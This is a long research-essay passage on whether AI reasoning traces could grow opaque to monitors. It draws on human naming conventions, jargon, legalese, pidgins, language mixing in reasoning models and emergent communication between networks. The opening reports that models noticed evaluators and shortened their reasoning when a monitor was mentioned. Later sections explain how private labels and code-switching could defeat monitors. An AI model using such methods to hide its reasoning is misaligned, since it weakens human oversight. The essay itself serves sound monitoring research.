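Some models also seem to take account of readers other than themselves. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. If the agents had been writing only what they needed for the task, mentioning a monitor should not have changed the length. Either some of the longer text was unnecessary, or the agents left out something useful when they shortened it. Neither would prove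 that they were hiding something.

### When one model reads another's reasoning

If a model's wording has a private sense, replacing it with ordinary synonyms should make the text less useful to the model. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by having a language model reword the beginning of a piece of reasoning and the original model continue from the new version. Accuracy hardly changed on most tasks, so the useful information was apparently in the text's ordinary meaning rather than its exact wording.

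*Reasoning Relay* (2025) took another approach. It cut off mathematics solutions partway through and had other models complete them, sometimes models from a different developer. The combined solutions were often about as accurate as the originals. An unfinished solution can therefore be useful to a reader with different training, at least in mathematics.

Neither experiment used models with the compressed style of Astra or Mythos 5. A better test would give a half-finished trace, along with the original prompt, to a fresh copy of the model that wrote it and to an equally capable model from another developer. If both could solve such problems on their own but only the copy benefited from the trace, the wording would have to contain something the other model had not learned to interpret.

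## Jargon and conventions formed through repeated use

People who keep referring to the same thing can also give a word a private meaning. Two engineers may start with "the pump that failed in the March test" and end up calling it "March". Such a name is a convention, which the engineers understand from their earlier use of it rather than from the word's ordinary meaning. Much professional jargon consists of conventions that have spread from a few people to a whole field. Conventions could also form in reasoning text, since a model working on a long problem may mention the same object dozens of times.

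### From a description to a name

In the 1960s, the psychologists Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had people repeatedly describe the same few abstract drawings to a partner, who had to put a matching set in the same order. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing Ideas about Reference*, report that one drawing was first called "an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand", then "the inverted martini glass", then "the martini glass" and finally "the martini".

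Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied the change with tangrams, figures made from seven simple shapes that vaguely resemble people or objects. Eight pairs of students sat on either side of a screen, each with cards showing the same 12 figures. One student, the director, told the other, the matcher, how to arrange the cards, and they could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with the figures in a new order each time. The whole task took about 25 minutes, and the pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

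| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
| Figures for which the matcher asked for more description | 36% | 3% |
| Figures for which the matcher asked the director to confirm a detail | 37% | 2% |
| Figures that the director named and the matcher simply accepted | 18% | 84% |

One director first said that a figure "looks like a person who's ice skating", but with two arms sticking out in front. In the second round the director called it "the person ice skating that has two arms", and from the fourth round on, "the ice skater". *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes a pair who used 54 words for one figure in the first round, 11 in the third and four in the sixth.

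The pairs usually shortened a description by keeping one idea that covered the whole figure and dropping the details. Sometimes they kept a distinctive part instead, so that "the guy in a sleeping bag" became "sleeping bag". By the sixth round, 77% of the names described only what a figure resembled, not its geometry. A resemblance is easy to remember, but people can see different ones in the same figure, as when another director saw the ice skater as a ballerina.

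The names also came to depend less on how many figures were left. In the first round, directors used 4.6 fewer words for each successive figure, partly because there were fewer others to confuse it with. By the sixth round, the drop was only 0.4 words per figure. The number of remaining figures fell just as fast in both rounds, so by the sixth, directors were relying on the names they had agreed on, which were already about as short as they could be.

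### How a partner fixes the meaning

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that a name comes into use only after both people have accepted it. One director said "the rabbit," heard a doubtful "uh," and added that the rabbit was asleep and had its head down. The matcher can also propose a different name. When a director described a person carrying something that looked like an upside-down hat, the matcher asked whether this was the guy pointing to the left. The director agreed and used that name in the next round.

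This process saves effort for the pair as a whole. The director can try a short name without being sure it is good enough, because the matcher will object if it isn't. In 1966, Krauss and Weinheimer tested whether such feedback mattered by having some people describe the drawings to a tape recorder for a future listener. With a live partner, the average description fell from ten words to two. Clark and Bangerter report that speakers without feedback did not shorten their descriptions at all, while Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs say only, of the same experiment, that these speakers shortened them less. In either case, people were reluctant to shorten a description when they couldn't tell whether the listener would still understand it.

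Once two speakers have agreed on a name for something, they tend to keep it even when a shorter one would do. Clark and Bangerter describe an experiment in which people had to pick out a particular shoe from a set that included three, so they called it something like "the dress shoe". When the other two shoes disappeared from the set, "the shoe" would have been enough, but most pairs went on saying "the dress shoe". Speakers were less likely to keep the longer name with a new partner.

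### What an overhearer misses

A monitor reading a model's reasoning is like someone listening to a conversation between other people. Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested such overhearers in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989), using tangrams again. Even those who heard every word from the start placed fewer figures correctly than the matchers. Those who began listening in the third round did even worse.

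The overhearers heard the same words as the matchers but couldn't interrupt. The director, who describes the shapes, moves on once the matcher understands, even if an overhearer is still puzzled. According to *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion*, overhearers understand more from a dialogue than from a monologue, because a dialogue exposes them to several ways of seeing the same shape. Reasoning text is usually closer to a monologue, so its readers probably get less of this help.

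Overhearers can still often understand a group's messages. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, showed people messages from other groups' tangram games and asked which of 12 figures each message described. Without seeing the earlier conversation, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Messages from the last round were only slightly harder to understand than those from the first. Longer messages were slightly easier to understand in one experiment and no easier in another.

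How unusual a message was mattered much more, and people had trouble with messages whose meaning was unlike what other groups had said in similar games. This is good evidence for treating brevity and opacity separately, since a short name can be easy to guess if many people would have chosen it.

Boyce and colleagues then picked ten games in which the players had developed especially unusual names, and showed each new reader all the messages from one game, in either the original order or a random order. The original order multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, and having played in the game multiplied them by a further 4.4 or so. For example, if readers of a shuffled game identified a figure 60% of the time, these ratios would imply 77% for readers of the ordered game and 94% for the players. The players may also have tried harder, so taking part may not explain all of their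 advantage.

A monitor would probably do worse than these readers on equally unusual names. The readers chose from 12 pictures and learned after each answer whether they were right. A monitor has no list of possible meanings for an unknown term in reasoning text, and nobody corrects its guesses. However, it can search the whole trace for the term's first use.

### Scientific acronyms

Scientists also coin short names for things they mention often, but they publish these names for readers who did not help coin them. Barnett and Doubleday (2020), in *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature*, searched more than 24 million titles and 18 million abstracts of health and medical papers for acronyms. They counted as an acronym any word in which at least half the characters were capital letters, such as "DNA" or "mRNA".

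In abstracts, the rate rose from 0.4 acronyms per 100 words in 1956 to 4.1 in 2019. The search found about 1.1 million different acronyms, most of them rare:

| Number of appearances, 1950–2019 | Share of all acronyms |
|---|---|
| Once | 30% |
| 2 to 10 times | 49% |
| More than 10,000 times | 0.2% |

Only 11% of new acronyms appeared in another paper in the same journal within a year. Shorter acronyms were reused more often, at 17% for those with two characters compared with 8% for those with five or more. New acronyms have also been taking longer to catch on since the mid-1960s.

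The search covered only titles and abstracts, so many acronyms may have been more useful than these figures suggest. An acronym that appeared once in an abstract may have appeared fifty times in the paper itself, where it saved the author a lot of repetition. Its failure to spread matters only to people who read other papers or who start this one in the middle.

Some acronyms save very little, even within a paper. Barnett and Doubleday point out that "HR" has as many syllables as "heart rate" and can also mean "hazard ratio" or "hour". "UA" has 18 meanings in medicine. Abstracts also grew longer as acronyms spread, from an average of 128 words in 1962 to 220 in 2019. Authors may have used the space they saved to say more, especially where journals limited word counts.

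### Packed noun phrases

Academic writers can also save words without inventing terms. The linguists Douglas Biber and Bethany Gray showed in *Challenging Stereotypes about Academic Writing* (2010) that academic writers pack information into noun phrases, often by putting one noun in front of another. This habit grew considerably during the twentieth century. Academic prose has fewer subordinate clauses than ordinary conversation, so its difficulty doesn't come from long chains of clauses.

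The invented phrase "pressure sensor calibration error" has four words, while "the error that results when someone has calibrated the pressure sensor badly" has 12. The short version leaves out the words that show how the nouns are related, so it could also refer to a mistake someone made during calibration, whether or not it affected any readings. A specialist usually knows which meaning is likely, but someone from another field has to guess.

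Packed noun phrases are an obvious way for a model to save tokens. Its training data includes many scientific papers, so it can already write such phrases, and a length penalty would favour them over full clauses. They would also be hard to detect by searching for strange words, because they use familiar words with their usual meanings and leave out only the links between those words.

### Economy, precision and belonging

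People use jargon for at least three reasons, only one of which is to save effort, as when a biologist writes "DNA" instead of "deoxyribonucleic acid."

Specialists also use jargon to be precise. Physicists distinguish velocity from speed because velocity includes direction. A car going round a bend at a steady 50 kilometres per hour has a constant speed but a changing velocity. Physicists use "velocity", though it is the longer word, because "speed" would sometimes be wrong. An outsider may not notice the difference, since the two words mean much the same in everyday English.

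People also use jargon to show that they belong to a group. The linguist Michael Halliday described extreme cases in *Anti-Languages* (1976), from groups that set themselves against the rest of society, such as Elizabethan vagabonds, Polish prisoners and criminals in Calcutta. Members replace the ordinary words for the things that matter most to them, and often keep inventing more. The Calcutta vocabulary had 21 words for "bomb" and 41 for "police", far more than anyone trying to save effort would learn. Halliday thought that such vocabularies help members keep secrets and maintain their own version of society, with its own values and ranks.

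In reasoning text, a term that serves economy should take fewer tokens than the phrase it replaces and stand for something the model mentions often. A term that serves precision can be longer, but replacing it with an ordinary word should lead to more mistakes. Outcome-based training does not reward a model for belonging to a group, so the desire to belong should not produce new terms. A model may still imitate the slang of programmers or mathematicians because it learned to write from their texts.

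### Legal language as a warning

In a series of experiments, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson found little support for the idea that legal jargon is useful because it is either shorter or more exact than plain English. We might expect it to be, since lawyers write for other lawyers and a misunderstanding can be expensive.

*Poor Writing, Not Specialized Concepts, Drives Processing Difficulty in Legal Language* (2022) compared contracts with other kinds of English and found that contracts contained more rare words that had common synonyms, and far more centre-embedding, in which one clause interrupts another. An invented example is "The tenant shall, unless the landlord, on receiving notice that the tenant intends to sublet, objects in writing, be free to sublet." Its 22 words can be cut to 15 without changing the meaning: "The tenant may sublet after giving the landlord notice, unless the landlord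 objects in writing."

People understood and remembered less of a contract written in the legal style than of a plain version with the same content. Centre-embedding, which places one clause inside another, hurt their memory of the text more than the other features of the style did. The main difficulty was thus holding the beginning of a sentence in mind while reading the inner clause, rather than a lack of legal knowledge.

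*Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023) found that lawyers, too, understood and remembered contracts better when they were written in plain language. They considered the plain contracts just as enforceable and of higher quality, and thought clients would be more likely to sign them. The researchers concluded that lawyers write in legalese out of convenience and tradition.

*Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (2024) asked people without legal training to write laws. They used more convoluted sentences than when they wrote unofficial texts with similar content. The researchers compare this to magic spells, whose odd wording marks them as having special power. People apparently know how a law is supposed to sound and imitate it, even when writing from scratch.

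A style can be hard to read and persist for centuries without being efficient for anyone. Likewise, if a passage of reasoning text is full of strange terms, we can't infer that the model has found a better way to think. To test that, a researcher would have to rewrite the passage in plain words, compare the token counts, and check whether the model does as well when it continues from the plain version. Lanham and colleagues ran this kind of rewording experiment, but on much older models.

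### When a new term pays

The chemical name in the earlier example appeared 20 times, but a label can save tokens even if the model uses it only once. Suppose a model writes a 12-token description and adds a 4-token definition such as "call this C1". If it later writes a 2-token label instead of repeating the description, it saves 10 tokens, or 6 after subtracting the definition.

We should therefore expect models to coin terms for things with long descriptions, such as a condition in a proof or a position in a puzzle, even if they recur only a few times.

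Leaving out the definition saves another 4 tokens. With the penalty of 0.0002 per token from the earlier worked example, this reduces the total penalty by only 0.0008, which is a weak incentive. A stronger reason to expect undefined terms is that a model gains nothing by explaining them to outsiders. It needs a definition only if it would otherwise lose track of what a term means. DeepSeek V3.2 listed its short names for the animals before using them, so explicit definitions won't disappear entirely.

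A reader of the whole trace can often work out an undefined term from the description that came before it. Someone who had heard "the person ice skating that has two arms" could probably follow "the ice skater". A monitor that sees only the end of a long trace would be more like the overhearers who joined in the third round.

### Which terms should last

Most of these terms should disappear at the end of the trace. The model starts each new attempt without access to its earlier text, so it may call the same condition "C1" in one attempt and "the parity rule" in the next. Only the changes that training made to its parameters carry over. Similarly, most scientific acronyms don't spread beyond the paper that introduced them.

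A few terms could last much longer. If the same kind of object appears in thousands of training problems, and attempts that use a certain short name for it tend to succeed or be shorter, training will make that name more likely. If several names work equally well, chance may decide which one becomes established. Developers could then pass the term on by training a later model on the earlier model's traces.

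A lasting term is a bigger problem for outsiders, such as monitors, because the model can use it without explaining it anywhere in the trace. The jargon in Claude Mythos 5's card-puzzle traces may include such terms, since the model practised that kind of puzzle repeatedly during training. Lasting terms aren't necessarily useful, and o3's recurring "watchers" and "Redwood" may not be.

Training also provides much less specific feedback than a human partner does. A matcher who doesn't understand "the rabbit" can object at once, and the director can fix that description. If a model misreads its own label, it may get the wrong answer and lose the reward, but the lost reward doesn't show which label caused the mistake. Over many attempts, training should still remove labels that confuse the model.

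### Do language models form conventions?

*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested whether language models that handle both images and text would shorten their descriptions as people do. The models played six rounds of a similar game. The whole conversation stayed in the model's context, so its earlier descriptions of each image were always available.

As listeners, the models of the time used the established names almost as well as people did, but as speakers they struggled to shorten their descriptions. Instructions written specifically for the game helped somewhat. Pretraining on human text had evidently taught the models to follow conventions but given them little tendency to form their own.

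Training can produce that tendency. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) had models play simulated games with each other and rewarded them both for being understood and for using short messages. When the trained speaker then played with people, its messages became 41% shorter over the course of games with photographs, and the listeners' success rate rose by 16%. Rewarding only success or only brevity was not enough. This fits the "zop" experiment, in which most people developed an efficient set of names only when they needed to be both quick and clear.

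*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reached a similar result without simulated games. Models trained on examples from natural human conversations became much better at forming conventions in the image game, although they had not practised it. A model can therefore learn to form conventions by imitating people as well as by being rewarded for it.

Like the image games, outcome-based training with a length penalty rewards both success and brevity, so it may encourage conventions in reasoning text. But reasoning text only has to be clear to the model that writes it, whereas the speaker in the games had to be clear to a separate listener.

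The speaker in *Success and Cost* learned by playing with other models, yet at least with photographs, its language stayed close enough to ordinary English for human partners to understand. This is encouraging, because the models could have settled on names that made sense only to them. But the human partners had followed each game from the first round, so the success rates don't show how well a newcomer would have understood the last round.

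Barnett and Doubleday's method suggests how to look directly for conventions in reasoning text. Researchers could take traces from successive stages of training and record each new term, whether a description comes before it, how often the model reuses it in the same trace, and whether it appears in traces for other problems. They could also compare each term's length in tokens with that of the phrase it replaces. If the lasting terms are mostly shorter and stand for things that come up often, economy is a good explanation. If a model instead has several terms for the same thing, like the 41 words for "police", something else must be keeping them in use.

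## Pidgins, isolated communities and mixed languages

People can change how a single word is used, as when two engineers call a pump "March". Some linguists think that the people who use a language can also shape its grammar. On this view, contact between strangers makes a language simpler, and isolation makes it harder for outsiders to learn. Strange reasoning text could therefore resemble either a pidgin, the makeshift language of people who have no other language in common, or the speech of a village that strangers rarely visit.

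### Pidgins, creoles, code-switching and borrowing

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pidgin | A simple language that develops between groups with no common language | Russenorsk, which Russian and Norwegian traders used in the Arctic |
| Creole | A native language that grew out of contact between languages, usually in a colony | Haitian Creole, whose vocabulary is mostly French |
| Code-switching | Moving between languages within one conversation | "I told her *que no podía ir*" ("that I couldn't go") |
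| Borrowing | Adopting a foreign word into one's own language | English "restaurant", from French |

*Creating a communication system from scratch* cites pidgins as evidence that people can learn to communicate without a common language. Pidgin speakers keep their own native languages, whereas children grow up speaking a creole. Code-switching and borrowing can look alike because both put foreign words into a sentence, but only code-switching requires knowing the other language. English speakers who know no French use the borrowed word "restaurants", with an English plural. Only someone who knows Spanish could finish the code-switched sentence in the table.

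Pidgins are easy to learn but not especially brief. Adults create them for trade or work and have little time to learn them. Each expression has to make sense to someone with a different native language and no shared history, so a small vocabulary and a few regular rules work best. Russenorsk had only a few hundred words, and one preposition, *på*, covered the meanings of many. In Tok Pisin, which began as a plantation pidgin and is now a national language of Papua New Guinea, a beard is *gras bilong fes*, or "grass of the face". Someone who knows the individual words can guess the meaning, but the phrase is longer than "beard".

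Linguists disagree about whether creoles are simple too. In *The World's Simplest Grammars Are Creole Grammars* (2001), John McWhorter argued that adult learners had dropped much of the grammar, and that creoles are too young to have built up the complications of older languages. The Haitian linguist Michel DeGraff says the belief that creoles are a special class of language is a myth with colonial roots. He points out that Haitian Creole has its own prefixes and suffixes, and sees no good evidence that it passed through a pidgin stage. Salikoko Mufwene argues in *The Ecology of Language Evolution* (2001) that creoles developed by the same processes as other languages and differ mainly in their social history. Because of this disagreement, creoles are poor evidence of what contact between strangers does to a language, and pidgins are a safer comparison.

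### Languages for insiders

In *The Consequences of Talking to Strangers* (2007), Alison Wray and George Grace compared languages that people use mainly within their own group with those they also use with outsiders. They expected the languages of closed groups to be more complex. *Adult Learning and Language Simplification* attributes similar views to the linguists Peter Trudgill and William Thurston, who associate complexity with small, stable groups that have dense social networks, little outside contact and much shared information.

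Members of such a group can leave much unsaid. They also have little reason to make irregular forms regular, since everyone learned them in childhood. *Linguistic correlates of societal variation* describes the languages of close-knit societies as having more irregular forms, more idioms and less transparent meanings. For example, an outsider who knows the English words "kick" and "bucket" still can't work out that "kick the bucket" means "die".

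*Language Structure Is Partly Determined by Social Structure* (Lupyan and Dale, 2010) gives an extreme example from Karok, a language of northwestern California. Karok verbs take one ending for throwing something into fire and another for throwing it into water, and neither ending is related to the word for fire or water. Occupations produce milder cases. *Speaker Input Variability Does Not Explain Why Larger Populations Have Simpler Languages* (2015) mentions that British sheep farmers use words such as "gimmer" and "freemartin", which other English speakers may not know.

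The theory makes a clearer prediction about opacity than about length. Lupyan and Dale argue that elaborate grammar makes a language more redundant, which may help infants learn it. When they compared translations of one document into 103 languages, those in languages with fewer speakers tended to be more redundant (a correlation of −0.56). But they also consider that small groups may prefer grammatical endings because these make sentences shorter than separate words do.

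### Testing the theory

Lupyan and Dale combined a grammar database with population figures for 2,236 languages. The number of speakers helped predict 26 of the 28 grammatical features they examined, and 23 after they controlled for language family. Languages with many speakers were more likely to express the future with a separate word, as English does with "will", and less likely to use a verb ending. Lupyan and Dale suspect that adult learners cause this difference, because endings are hard to learn later in life and a language that many adults learn tends to lose them.

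Their data had gaps, with a typical feature recorded for only 218 languages. Population is also an imprecise measure, because languages with many speakers tend to have more foreign learners and more contact with neighbours. Limor Raviv, Antje Meyer and Shiri Lev-Ari separated group size from these other factors in a 2019 laboratory experiment. Groups of four or eight people invented languages by describing moving shapes to each other in made-up words.

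A systematic language might use one syllable for each shape and another for each direction, rather than an unrelated name for every scene, so that a newcomer could work out the name of an unfamiliar combination. The larger groups developed more systematic languages, faster and more consistently. The small groups differed more from one another, which suggests that chance has more influence in a small community.

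*The Relationship Between Community Size and Iconicity in Sign Languages* points out that large communities face more obstacles: new information takes longer to reach everyone, people's ways of communicating vary more, and strangers meet more often. Systematic names may help because nobody can memorise everyone else's inventions. The mechanism is uncertain, however, since the 2015 work on speaker variability concluded that differences between speakers do not explain why larger populations have simpler languages.

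The strongest evidence against the theory comes from Shcherbakova, Michaelis and colleagues (2023), in *Societies of strangers do not speak less complex languages*. They used a newer and more complete database to study 1,291 languages, and measured two kinds of complexity: how far a grammar relies on attached markers such as endings, and how many distinctions it requires speakers to make. Māori speakers, for example, have to choose between a "we" that includes the listener and a "we" that doesn't.

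Shcherbakova and colleagues also dealt more thoroughly with shared ancestry, which matters because sister languages that inherited the same endings from one ancestor are not independent pieces of evidence. After allowing for ancestry and location, they found no sign that more open societies have simpler grammars. The few links they found were weak or moderate, and linked more open societies to more complex grammars. Ancestry accounted for 92% of the variation in attached markers and 68% of the variation in required distinctions. Votic, with 25 speakers, makes fewer distinctions than its close relative Estonian, which has more than a million.

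The same researchers reanalysed Lupyan and Dale's data and found only an extremely weak effect of population, which disappeared when they left out the languages with the most missing information. The role of adult learners is also in doubt. *Language structure is influenced by the number of speakers* (2019) found an effect of population but seemingly none of the proportion of non-native speakers. *Still No Evidence for an Effect of the Proportion of Non-Native Speakers* (2024) analysed the question further and reached the same conclusion about non-native speakers.

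These results make it hard to argue that closed communities have more grammar in general. They are weaker evidence about irregular forms and idioms, which are the bigger problem for an outsider, because Shcherbakova and colleagues measured neither. The researchers acknowledge that, in comparisons of closely related varieties such as dialects of English or German, those with more contact with foreign learners seem to have fewer irregular and opaque forms. Those comparisons cover only a handful of cases. The 2019 experiment is the best evidence that small groups tolerate less systematic language, but its languages were only hours old.

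### A community of one

A model that writes reasoning only for itself is like a community with one member. Running thousands of copies doesn't enlarge that community, because every copy will interpret an odd expression in much the same way. If language does become more opaque in closed groups, the effect should be strongest in reasoning text.

Pidgins form under conditions nearly opposite to those of a model's reasoning. Their speakers have no common language, little practice and no shared past to rely on. A model is fluent before it begins to reason at length, and its reader knows everything it knows. The two comparisons therefore lead to different predictions.

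| | If reasoning text is like a pidgin | If it is like a closed community's language |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Few words with broad meanings | Many special terms |
| Names for new things | Phrases a stranger could work out | Labels only insiders understand |
| Grammar | Regular | Irregular, with fixed phrases |
| What an outsider needs | A short word list and a view of the situation | Knowledge of the group's past |

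The worst passages from Claude Mythos 5's card puzzle are more like the language of a closed community, since a short word list would not have made them readable. However, repeated references to the same cards could also explain their private terms, without a theory about community size.

The comparison with closed communities is limited because their oddities accumulate over many generations, as children learn from their elders. A model can give an existing word a private sense at once, but to develop a private grammar it would have to abandon the regular one it learned in pretraining, so private labels seem more likely. The experimental evidence also doesn't cover reasoning text, since even the smallest groups in the 2019 experiment had four members who had to understand one another.

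Pidgins are a better comparison for messages between different models, such as a buyer's agent from one developer negotiating with a seller's agent from another. A private label would often fail with a new partner, so a reward for successful deals should favour regular, easily guessed expressions. But such models already share English, so they don't need to build a simpler language from scratch. Two models that always worked together might also develop private conventions, as pairs of people do. Experiments with populations of neural networks offer more direct evidence on this.

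### Language mixing in reasoning text

Some reasoning text mixes languages, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the base model, which was pretrained on several languages, mainly English and Chinese.

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave several models 500 mathematics problems in both Chinese and English and counted how often their reasoning switched languages, ignoring formulas and other symbols that both languages share. The table shows the results for the Chinese versions.

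| Model | Latest kind of training | Problems with a switch | Average switches per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and preferences | 8.8% | 0.36 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 77.4% | 7.22 |
| QwQ-32B | Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 29.2% | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human examples and preferences | 8.4% | 0.39 |
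| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 10.9% | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 27.1% | 4.39 |

Training on human examples and preferences seems to suppress language mixing, probably because people mostly write and prefer answers in one language. Outcome-based training seems to bring it back. Li and colleagues call this conclusion preliminary because the models also differ in other ways. None of these models switched languages on more than 0.6% of the English problems, so nearly all the mixing was English appearing in Chinese text.

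R1-Zero's low figure is surprising, since DeepSeek had reported mixing as one of the model's main faults. Li and colleagues suspect the figure is low because they always took the model's most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. If a Chinese word has a probability of 95% and its English equivalent 5%, random drawing produces the English word one time in 20, and their method never does. Some of R1-Zero's mixing may therefore be due to chance. Chance can't explain the mixing by QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed languages on most problems even though every English word it produced was the most probable next token.

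Li and colleagues also tracked a small model during reinforcement learning on mathematics. The share of its solutions that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% after 1,800 steps. Up to step 800, mixed solutions scored higher on average than those in one language, so the training algorithm would have reinforced mixing whether or not it caused the higher scores. At step 1,200, solutions in one language scored higher, at 0.61 compared with 0.56 for mixed ones. This reversal may be due to chance, because the published percentages are all consistent with a sample of only 64 solutions, of which nine would have been in one language at that step.

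### Whether mixing helps

Some language switches have an obvious use. In one Chinese solution, QwQ-32B-Preview used the English word "undefined" for division by zero. One Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless", and another can also mean "not yet defined". Each takes two tokens, while "undefined" takes one. The model also used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division" and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute". Sometimes it changed language completely when it got stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

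Li and colleagues tested how mixing languages affects accuracy by preventing QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words when it reasoned about the Chinese problems. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. But on 118 questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. Blocking words can also force a model into phrasing it would not normally use, which might lower accuracy even if mixing had no benefit.

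The researchers then compared solutions with and without a switch at particular points. Across 2,670 such points in solutions to the exam questions, switching made no difference to whether the final answer was right in 76% of cases, helped in 14% and did harm in 10%. These effects may not all be due to language, because changing any word in a long solution can alter what follows. Replacing words with synonyms in the same language would show how often that happens.

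Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) found evidence for a simpler explanation in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, that models reason best in their strongest languages. They gave models logic puzzles in six languages and restricted the reasoning to particular scripts. On Hindi puzzles, restricting three models to the Latin alphabet raised their accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms. Reasoning in the Hindi script gave the worst results. On English, French and Chinese puzzles, the language's own script worked about as well as no restriction, and a different script did considerably worse.

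Allowing both Latin and Chinese scripts was no better than allowing only one, so the gains came from using a strong language rather than from combining two. In the largest model whose internal vectors Wang and colleagues examined, the middle layers mostly pointed to Latin-script words even when the puzzle was in Hindi, and Hindi script appeared only in the final layers. Similarly, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that R1 may reason in English about a question in a language other than English or Chinese, and suggest that the reason may be its base model's reliance on those two languages.

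A planned mixture can still be useful. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) had a model write example reasoning that kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean and put the rest in English. In most cases, this mixture gave better results than either language alone. It let the models reason in English, their stronger language, without translating the important words of the question.

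### Code-switching, pidgin or noise

Mixing has also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The model's February 2026 system card includes tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that checks AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, that is about 55 tokens instead of one or two. The figures leave out foreign words written in the Latin alphabet, such as Spanish words, and a single word in another script may take several tokens.

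The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English words in otherwise English sentences. They appeared more often when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops.

This mixing does not resemble a pidgin, because the models can already use both languages and keep the vocabulary and grammar of each instead of building a reduced language. Some of the technical terms are closer to borrowings, since Chinese mathematicians also write names such as "Cauchy" in Latin letters.

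Code-switching best describes most of the remaining cases. Bilingual people can mix languages freely with others who know both, but they usually keep to one language with someone who knows only that one. A model reading its own text can always process both languages. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in models, which mixed languages in their reasoning but mostly gave final answers in the language of the question. This doesn't show that the models adapt to their readers, because training usually checks the answer and leaves the language of the reasoning unconstrained.

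Li and colleagues go further and call language mixing a deliberate strategy, but their results fit a weaker claim better. Most of the switches they tested on the exam questions changed nothing, and a habit that helps only slightly more often than it hurts could spread without any strategy.

The foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex's loops could still plausibly be noise, since the model may have lost track of the problem there. Researchers could test this by adapting Lanham and colleagues' rewording experiment, replacing the foreign words with English equivalents both inside and outside loops.

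Coherent code-switching makes reasoning text mildly opaque to monitors. Readers who don't know the language can look up a foreign word in a dictionary or ask a multilingual model what it means. Neither would help if the reasoning model had also given the word a private sense, and counting the scripts in the text would not reveal this.

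## Languages that neural networks develop with each other

Researchers in a field called emergent communication study neural networks that begin with no language. They give two networks a set of meaningless symbols and a task that neither can do alone, and reward them for success. These experiments show how the reward shapes the code they develop when nothing else influences it. Reasoning models start from human language, so later experiments with networks that had already learned some English are a closer comparison.

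### The signalling game

Most of these experiments use some version of a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in *Convention* (1969). Lewis wanted to explain how signals could acquire meanings without a prior agreement, which would itself require a language. For neural networks, one round runs as follows:

1. The sender sees an object, such as a red circle.
2. It sends one or more symbols from a fixed set.
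3. The receiver, which doesn't know which object the sender means, reads the symbols and chooses an object.
4. If the choice is right, both networks receive a reward of 1. Otherwise both receive 0.
5. The training algorithm makes rewarded choices more likely in both networks.

At first the networks act at random, so they succeed only by chance. Each success makes the sender more likely to use that message for that object and the receiver more likely to interpret it that way, until the two share a code.

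Suppose there are four objects, and each message consists of two symbols, each of which is either A or B. The table shows two codes that the networks could develop.

| Object | Systematic code | Tangled code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | AA | AA |
| Red square | AB | AB |
| Blue circle | BA | BB |
| Blue square | BB | BA |

In the systematic code, the first symbol always gives the colour and the second always gives the shape. In the tangled code, the meaning of the second symbol depends on the first, so A means "circle" after A but "square" after B. Each code gives every object its own message, so two networks that share either code win every round and get an average reward of 1. If the sender used one code and the receiver the other, they would win only on red objects and get 0.5. The reward therefore pushes the networks towards a shared code, but not towards the one that is easier to read.

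An outsider who knows the messages for the two red objects, and knows that B in first place means "blue", would expect BA to mean "blue circle". This guess is right in the systematic code but wrong in the tangled one.

There are 24 ways to match four messages to four objects, and eight of them are systematic. The proportion is far smaller in larger worlds. If 64 objects vary in three features with four values each, and messages have three symbols from an alphabet of four, only 82,944 of about 10⁸⁹ possible codes are systematic. Training doesn't pick a code at random, so these proportions don't give the odds that it will produce a systematic one. But if a systematic code appears, something other than the reward must have favoured it.

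### Codes developed from nothing

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), two networks played a game with photographs of 463 kinds of things, such as cats, apples and cars. Both networks saw the same two photographs, but only the sender knew which was the target. It sent a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, and the receiver then chose a photograph. After 50,000 training games, the receiver chose correctly at least 99% of the time with every design the researchers tried.

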